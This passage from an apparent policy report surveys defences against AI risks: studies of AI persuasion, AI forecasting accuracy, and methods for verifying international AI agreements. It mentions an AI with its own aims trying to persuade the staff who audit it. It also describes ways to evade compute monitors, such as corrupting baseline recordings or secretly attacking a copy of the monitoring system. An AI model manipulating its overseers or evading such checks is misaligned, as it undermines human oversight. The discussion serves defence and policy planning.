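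AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by just under 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizable effects on political behaviour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

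When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both AI and human persuaders.

These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with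 21 for the single open conversation.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the strong laboratory results have carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that real influence may be harder to achieve. Still, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them.

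Reach can matter more than the size of the effect, though. Suppose a campaign texts 10 million voters and 1% of them have a full conversation. A 21-point effect would change 21,000 answers, or about 3,000 after several months if it faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. If a company's chatbot covertly argued one side to 10 million regular users, a 1-point effect would change 100,000 answers. The smaller effect is less certain, and rival chatbots might argue the other way, but it would be a mistake to dismiss covert persuasion because its effect on each person is small.

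### Which defence against persuasion is urgent

Audits of popular chatbots for covert political argument should therefore start early. Users can't easily notice a slight slant in their own conversations, and auditors need a record of normal behaviour to compare later models with.

Developers can apply other defences quickly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Several models could argue either side, but instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and later corrections undid the damage. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Someone with an open-weight model can leave out the instruction, but must still find people willing to talk to it.

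Telling people that they are talking to an AI may even make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person had written them. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief teaching about AI gave people some protection. Labels on political chatbots should probably state both that the chatbot is an AI and that it may be trying to persuade the user.

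The people who supervise AI systems may need protection from AI persuasion sooner than voters do. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with aims of its own could try to persuade the staff who audit it. Those staff have to read what it writes, often at length, whereas voters can ignore it. A company could limit how much a model writes when it argues for its own work, and have someone else check its claims before anyone acts on them. The experiments suggest that a length limit would remove AI's advantage over the best human debaters but leave it about as persuasive as they are.

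## Forecasting and decision tools

Decisions to buy masks early, restrict a model or drop one defence to finish another all depend on uncertain predictions about what will happen and when. This is the main argument for building forecasting and decision tools before other defences. Forethought reasons that people have to identify a danger before they can agree on a response and carry it out, so anything that helps them identify dangers helps with every danger.

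Suppose a government can rush only one of two defences. Each would prevent 100 units of harm if its threat arrives first, and none otherwise. If officials guess, they choose correctly half the time and prevent 50 units on average. With a forecasting tool that is right 70% of the time, they prevent 70 on average. Over ten such choices, the tool prevents an extra 200 units, twice what any one defence could prevent. If the tool arrives after eight of the choices have been made, it prevents only an extra 40.

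The other argument is about speed. Forethought expects technology to change much faster once AI automates AI research, while people keep thinking at their usual pace. Tools for forecasting, policy analysis and rapid learning would let officials keep up for longer, so Forethought wants them ready before AI becomes more general or more dangerous.

### What the tools do

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model inside a program that makes it research a question in stages. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

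To apply the percentile rule with such a tool, a planner could ask, for each of the next 24 months, how likely it is that attackers will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by the end of that month. The deadline for a defence that has to be ready by the 10th percentile is the first month in which that probability reaches 10%. At $8 each, the 24 questions would cost $192, which is cheap enough to repeat every month.

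Fact-checking and source-tracing tools help people weigh the evidence they already have. Source tracing follows a claim back to whoever made it first. Suppose officials see four reports of a laboratory leak, each twice as likely to appear if the leak is real than if it isn't. If the officials start from even odds and the reports are independent, the leak is 94% likely (odds of 16 to 1). If a tool finds that all four reports copied one social media post, the officials have only one report's worth of evidence, and the probability falls to 67% (2 to 1). Forethought would also use AI to check how truthful other AI systems are, and to show which parts of a strategy need rethinking when a new fact emerges.

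Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches two more tools that officials could use. One produces scenarios on request. Hospital managers could ask what would happen if criminals could download an equivalent of Astra in March while half the hospitals' software was still unrepaired, then change one assumption and ask again. The other gathers and analyzes public information, known as open-source intelligence. AI can already do parts of this work. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent from the forecasting company Preseen that read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour.

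### How accurate AI forecasters are

Most forecasting contests use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 or 0), and averages the results. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, turns this into an index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasting earns 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Standard chatbots with no special preparation score just over 61.

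The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably already done so.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares today's AI with forecasts that people made in July 2024, mostly working alone. The institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

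The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. Ten professionals form one team and the ten best bots form the other, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the scores so far. A negative score means the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
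|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

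Good Judgment also suspects AI forecasters of copying prediction-market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and one older model's forecasts matched those prices almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, including superforecasters and AI systems, reliably beat the market price.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, partly answer the suspicion. They blocked the agents from prediction-market sites, and the best agents still matched market prices on 54 questions. But on the full set of 287, the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and on about a quarter of the questions the agents did worse than that forecast. They sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, a mistake that better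 source tracing might prevent.

Some of the remaining forecasting error may be due to chance. Astral Codex Ten quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of how accurately these events can be predicted. If they are right, AI will mainly help by making good forecasts fast and cheap.

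### Long-range questions

These contests mostly cover events a few months away. Planners need forecasts of events years away, often without precedent, and the evidence on such forecasts is less encouraging.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models 60 days of figures from a simulated epidemic that was growing exponentially, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Public-health measures later brought cases down. More capable models made worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). They recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far. When growth was linear before a similar fall, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61).

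The same thing happened with real figures for measles, COVID-19 and American house prices. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

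Yes-or-no forecasting contests can hide errors about extreme outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance that cases will pass 1,000, and the true number turns out to be 500. They get the same score, even if one had 2,000 cases in mind as the bad outcome and the other had 2 million. A government that bought masks for the bad outcome would buy four times as many as it needed on the first forecaster's advice, and 4,000 times as many on the second's. Planners should therefore ask forecasters for the whole range of outcomes and check the extremes by hand.

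Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) that year. AI did so within months. This may be partly because they favoured the status quo. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes an instruction to favour it "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice works well for elections but probably not for AI capabilities. A planner could run the same question with and without the instruction and see how far the forecast date moves.

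Choosing between defences also requires forecasting what each would change, which is difficult. For example, governments buy more masks when they expect an outbreak, so large purchases may be associated with more deaths even though the masks save lives. AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025, and researchers told Alexander that it still trails the best superforecasters. They are now testing it on the strategy game Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it made.

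### From a forecast to a better decision

Traders can turn a good forecast directly into a good decision. One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy profits. The Financial Times tried an AI forecaster on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, where competition is much stronger. Good Judgment reports that the forecaster relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market.

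Unlike a trader, an official needs other people to agree before acting on a probability. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, published an example of this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It presents the probabilities and reasoning of three AI systems beside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can see where they differ.

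Trading profits are therefore weak evidence that an AI forecaster would improve a ministry's decisions. A government could test this by giving the forecaster to a random half of its purchasing teams and comparing how many orders from each half arrived in time.

### Reasons for doubt

Traders already pay for good forecasts, so these tools may arrive without any help, and for short-range forecasting they largely have. Alexander puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems, so subsidising a general forecaster would achieve very little. Forethought replies that the market has gaps and takes time to fill them. Traders have little reason to pay for a forecast of how many lives a mask stockpile would save, or for fact-checking that everyone can use, so funders should put their money into tools like these.

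Trust is a harder problem. Forecasters earn it through a track record, and a record on five-year questions takes five years to build. Wang and colleagues' method of testing models on past dates shortens the wait, but it works only for recent events, those after a model's training ended. Even enthusiasts can reject forecasts they dislike. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer had allies working for such a treaty, admitted to rejecting the figures after complaining that other people wouldn't listen. Rejecting them may have been right, since the question is far from anything the systems have been tested on. Officials will also have to decide whether to trust unwelcome forecasts, and they will have less time to think about it.

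Whoever controls a trusted forecaster also gains some power over the people who rely on it. Harford cites the writer Carissa Véliz, who warns that the surest way to predict where people will be is to make them be there. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. Developers also decide which questions their models will answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions. Officials can protect themselves by comparing forecasters from several companies and publishing the results. Rivals may avoid some conflicts if both can predict what will happen. Neither helps if one company or government keeps a much better forecaster to itself.

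A reader with experience of scenario planning objected to Forethought's scenario tool, arguing that few people may ever read the finished scenarios and that much of the benefit comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. If the tool does this work, the reader warned, officials may lose the skill, feel less concern for future generations and consider only the options it lists. Harford adds that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

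The objection holds for large decisions, but participants in planning exercises can still use AI. They could write down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, then argue about the differences. Most smaller decisions never get a planning exercise because bringing experts together is slow and expensive, so an AI scenario would not replace one.

### When the tools have to be ready

No single dangerous capability sets the deadline for these tools. A forecast has to arrive before the decision it informs, and for a defence that decision is when to start:

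deadline for the tool = deadline for the defence − lead time of the defence

If masks must be in place by month 36 and take 18 months to buy and distribute, officials have to accept the forecast by month 18. If they want to watch the forecasting tool for a year before relying on it, they need it by month 6. Such tools must therefore be ready before work starts on the slowest defences. If work on a defence should already have started, a forecast can only help officials decide what to drop.

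Tools that help people keep up with very fast AI progress need to be ready before AI takes over most AI research. Nobody can predict precisely when that will happen, and AI companies may see it coming long before governments do.

AI forecasting software is ready for questions a few months ahead, but officials' habits are slow to change. For long-range and conditional questions, the software may not be ready in time either. A ministry could start recording its own forecasts alongside an AI's now, because better AI won't shorten the time it takes to collect a year of results.

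## Verifying agreements about AI

Verification tools, which check that others are keeping an agreement, have to be ready before governments or companies want to sign one. That deadline depends on politics, and a crisis can bring it forward with little notice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated fairly quickly.

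If verification tools are late, governments may still sign agreements but leave out whatever they can't check. In the early 1960s, as War on the Rocks recounts, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to settle the doubtful cases, and the treaty they signed in 1963 didn't cover underground tests.

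Interest in an AI agreement is growing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone would also need to check compliance with the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, their presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

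Rules about weapons are among the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025, and how well they could after five years of serious effort. The rating rose from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI weapons and from "no" to "yes" for rules on what data centres compute, so preparation matters most for the data centre rules.

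### What inspectors would check

Suppose a company declares that it used its 10,000 AI chips throughout April to answer customers' questions with an approved model. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that this model produced the recorded answers, that it passes the required safety tests, that the company's records account for everything the chips did, and that the company has no other large collection of chips.

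The third task is to account for how chips are used. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, 360,000 remain unexplained. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, such a run takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The unexplained hours from one month are too few to hide a run of that size, but two months' worth would be enough.

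### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that most methods would need years of research. The published estimates for the main ones vary a great deal:

| Method | Works with existing chips? | Estimated readiness | Likely slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips, installing cameras | yes | immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | getting permission to enter |
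| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | yes | little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | protecting those who speak |
| Separate devices that record data traffic | yes | perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) | testing them against cheating |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | yes, in one version | under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) | making and fitting them |
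| Security features already in some chips | some | available, but perhaps not secure against states (Scher and Thiergart) | closing the security gaps |
| New features in future chips | no | several years (Harack and colleagues) | replacing the old chips |

Harack and colleagues estimated that the recording devices would take several months, assuming focused work. More than a year later, the devices are still at the pilot stage, and they have probably not had that focused work.

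### Counting the chips

Inspectors can only monitor chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total.

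New chips are easier to track. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

Chips sold before tracking begins make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors will have to find them later. For example, if factories ship a million chips a month and 5% go to buyers nobody can trace, about the share in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, each month without tracking would add 50,000 chips to find. That is enough for five hidden data centres of 10,000 chips each. Starting tracking a year late would add 600,000 chips.

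Satellites can find the larger data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a cluster of 100,000 chips would escape detection.

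### Why limits on computing weaken

Any rule based on computing alone would weaken over time if, as Ho and colleagues estimate, training methods become six times as efficient each year. In the bookkeeping example, a model that takes 700,000 chip-hours today would take about 116,000 in a year, so one month's unexplained hours would then be enough for three such models. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in about 15 months, and satellites might no longer find it.

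Governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans that start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, then in less than four years a run at the lowest limit would achieve what a run at the highest achieves today. Watching known chips would still work as the limit fell, because inspectors check each chip separately, but searching for hidden chips would get much harder.

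*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing. In principle, this would close the gap left by restricting only computing. But restrictions on algorithms would be hard to verify, because a better training method may be a few pages of code, which satellites cannot detect.

### Devices for existing chips

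*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash, the same kind of code that signing cameras use, for everything that passes through. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. An optical splitter shows the operator exactly what the device sends out, so inspectors can't use the device to spy. Later, inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results.

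If an operator misreports just 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of catching at least one false record, however much data the centre handles. The device can't stop a hidden computation inside the building, but it makes the results hard to get out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

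The secure facility is harder, because neither government trusts the other's computers. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore brings its own computer, both computers repeat the work, and no result leaves the facility unless their results match. Cankaya aims for a system that can be installed in weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible at full scale.

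Other devices measure the electricity a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software compared the sensor's readings with a baseline recorded during permitted work and flagged any that looked different. It caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

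An operator could also corrupt the baseline recordings that set the monitor's alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of baseline recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training. The tests also used a very small model, and no operator adjusted its methods to beat the monitor.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent large training runs without reading anyone's data. Engineers could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the far larger updates that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. This probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

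Some prototypes are now in larger tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which records traffic and repeats computations on one rack of H200s. It also describes a site where the startup Lucid Computing has a government-funded team attack verification devices on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These tests should be more informative than another design on paper, though one rack is much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

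### Waiting for new chips

Monitoring built into the chip could give the most detailed evidence. But chip companies would have to design it, and foreign governments would have to believe it had no other purpose. Harack and colleagues note that the only known ways to examine a finished chip completely would destroy it.

New chips also take time to replace old ones. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, factories add a million a month and nobody retires any. If all new chips have monitoring starting two years from now, monitored chips will make up 35% of the total four years from now. If monitoring starts a year later, they will make up only 18% by then. Any agreement in the next few years will therefore depend on devices that fit existing chips.

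### What AI can speed up

AI can help design these devices and look for flaws in them before inspectors rely on them. It could also sort through thousands of false alarms. Cankaya proposes having AI agents examine records inside the secure facility and release only a minimal verdict. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. Operators can erase what an AI inspector has seen, which they can't do with a human inspector. But both governments would first have to be satisfied that nobody had tampered with the AI.

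A government that wants to cheat on an agreement can use AI too. It could build a copy of the monitoring system and have AI attack the copy in secret until an attack works. Cankaya thinks inspectors still have an advantage, because the government has to fool every layer of monitoring every time to stay undetected.

AI will do much less to speed up manufacturing, installation and negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* suggests that bureaucratic capacity may limit U.S.-China talks sooner than mistrust does, because many agencies with overlapping responsibilities have to take part. Governments may also fail to use even a good inspection right. AMC Insights (2026) observes that they have historically not demanded special inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity should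 trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would still have to agree to that rule themselves.

### Treaty first or tools first?

It is unclear who will pay for verification before there is a treaty. A company that installs monitoring bears the cost and reveals something about its business, while its rivals do neither. Harack and colleagues accept that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

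Governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI if they can't check on their rivals. Cankaya and colleagues quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, who was unsure about pausing AI because China might not pause too. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Amodo cites Project Vela, American research on detecting nuclear tests that began in 1959, four years before the test-ban treaty. Talks were already under way by then, so Vela shows only that governments will fund verification research before they sign a treaty, not before they start negotiating.

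The sceptic's argument applies mainly to full installation. A data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each contains $3 billion of chips. If monitoring costs 1 to 10% of that, the total would be $30 million to $300 million, and few companies will spend that much without a treaty or a domestic law. Engineers can start building prototypes and testing them with attacks without either. Five engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $500,000 for six months, which a charity could afford. Chip tracking can also start without a treaty or law, and governments may want it anyway to enforce export controls.

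Rivals could do some of this research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the risks of leaking secrets and advancing dangerous capabilities, and finds that verification may be a suitable subject. American and Chinese researchers helped write *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for research that both countries can trust. If engineers from both countries have already tried to break the same device, their governments can begin negotiations with evidence that neither has to take on the other's word.

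## Published roadmaps and what they put first

Defences need funding before the danger is obvious, and since early 2025 several organisations have published lists of the projects they think deserve it. The lists cover fairly similar dangers but differ on how much of the protection should come from AI, and most give no dates.

### Who wrote the lists

Forethought's March 2025 list covers only AI applications. Some help people understand what is happening, such as forecasters and fact-checkers. Others help them reach agreements, such as automated negotiators and treaty monitors. The rest deal with particular dangers, for example by automating safety research or watching for pandemic pathogens. Forethought doesn't rank these groups, but it says about 30% of the people now working on existential risk should work on them, and perhaps more than half once the tools become important. It argues that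 these people could direct far more AI labour than they could supply themselves, and that they could work in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for influence over a few decisions.

Some parts of that advice have held up better than others, because the market has already produced good short-range forecasters. The advice also conflicts with Cotra's suggestion that people with general skills consider stockpiling and similar work.

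The Institute for Progress asked outside experts for 16 proposals and published them in 2025. According to the institute's foreword, a project qualified if companies were unlikely to do it by default, it could be finished or fully set up by 2030, and rapid AI progress made it particularly important. Seven of the proposals concern security. One is the Great Refactor, and the others cover pathogen detection, AI for defending software, protecting AI models from hostile states, testing models for hidden bad behaviour, mathematical proof, and chips that can show how they are being used.

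In January 2026 IFP turned its collection, *The Launch Sequence*, into a rolling call for ideas. It now also wants projects that help institutions adapt, and projects that charities can fund without waiting for the government. IFP pays authors $10,000 for a published plan and introduces them to funders. The collection has since gained one project, on getting precision medicines to the right place in the body.

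In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider which challenges from very fast AI progress people can't leave for later AI to solve. Some need early action because the opportunity to address them will pass. The United States and China might agree today that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but only until AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour general improvements in decision-making, since these would help with many challenges, including ones nobody has foreseen.

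Two newer programmes have funding. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, put the company's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of its resilience work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba chooses four areas where near-term risks are large and work could have an immediate impact: biology, software security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces an independent nonprofit that will use advanced AI against biological threats.

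The table also includes Snyder-Beattie's pandemic plan, which comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

| Roadmap | Why these projects | What comes first | Money | Dates | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | reduce the worst risks; people can speed them up | no order | none given | none | for some tools |
| IFP | market won't build them in time | no order | varies; about $100 million for the Great Refactor | 2030 for the whole 2025 collection | for most security projects |
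| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | later AI can't do them in time | better decisions in general | none given | mostly events, such as the automation of AI research | yes, broadly |
| Snyder-Beattie's plan | work against any pathogen | respirators | under $500 million for 30 million masks | end of 2027 | engineered pandemics |
| Zaremba | large, near-term risks | four areas, unranked | over $130 million in early grants | none | one or more per area |
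| Cabinet Office | AI can help against biological threats | early detection; vaccines and treatments | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from companies | none | biological threats in general |

The agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people helped with several of them. Zaremba, Kathleen Fisher and Matt Clifford all advise IFP on which ideas to develop. Fisher is the chief executive of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Clifford is its founding chair. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought.

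### What people have funded since

The largest result from IFP's collection is in science, where IFP reports that a proposal for new kinds of research institution inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation. Another proposal led to a charitable fund that will buy drug companies' regulatory documents, which could be used to train AI. The security proposals have had less success. Herbie Bradley, a co-author of the Great Refactor, won grants to explore founding the nonprofit it describes. Other authors continue to work on model security at the research organisation RAND and on pathogen sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, though they might well have done so without the collection.

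The OpenAI Foundation has also announced more money for science than for resilience so far. It launched its medical programme in April with $100 million, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The total is more than $225 million, compared with the roughly $130 million that Zaremba was finalising for resilience. The foundation expects to put $25 billion into the two fields over the coming years but hasn't said how it will divide the money.

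One of the resilience grants gives SecureBio $17.2 million to expand its early-warning system for outbreaks and get results faster. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for dangerous biological abilities, so the grant gives it a reason to go easy on the company. A separate division does the testing, and it published serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards while the grant was still undecided. That is reassuring, although a gradual softening of its criticism would be harder to notice.

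The largest single commitment is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which promises $1 billion in subsidised AI models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that American operators come first. OpenAI announced the programme on 3 September, about three weeks before GLM-5.3 was openly available, so hardly any of the help can have reached a hospital in time. The training and support may prove more valuable than the models, because Project Glasswing found many flaws and there were few volunteers to repair them.

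Britain's programme is smaller but includes more public money. The government has set aside £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for the new lab (EconoTimes, *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget*, 2026). Another £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute (Ingham, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, 2026). The lab's headline figure of £300 million includes up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are contributing computing credits, model access and technical help rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The announcement named no director, site or start date.

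Credits pay for thinking work, so they reduce C/s in the lead-time formula but hardly affect P. A laboratory can't use them to buy sequencing machines or pay nurses to run a trial, so up to two thirds of its resources can't go towards the steps that usually take longest.

Private investors are paying for some defences too. Red Queen Bio has raised $36 million to design antibodies against bird flu and future viruses, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026).

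### Where the lists disagree

IFP gives science ten of its 17 current entries, more than it gives security. It argues partly that earlier medicines would save lives, and partly that a programme serving several goals can attract more political support. It cites the CHIPS and Science Act, which won over people concerned with national security as well as advocates of basic science. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise presents the British package as a way to spread AI's benefits, help British companies grow and keep the country safe.

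Forethought leaves general science off its list. It accepts that better crops, for example, might reduce the risk of war by preventing hunger, but guesses that more direct tools matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting some of the benefits early could improve safety, because societies tend to spend more on preventing disasters as they grow richer, so wealth that arrives before the worst dangers could make people more careful. This argument is plausible over decades, but early wealth seems much less likely to help with a deadline two years away. The early record also suggests that science gets more of the money when a list includes both science and security.

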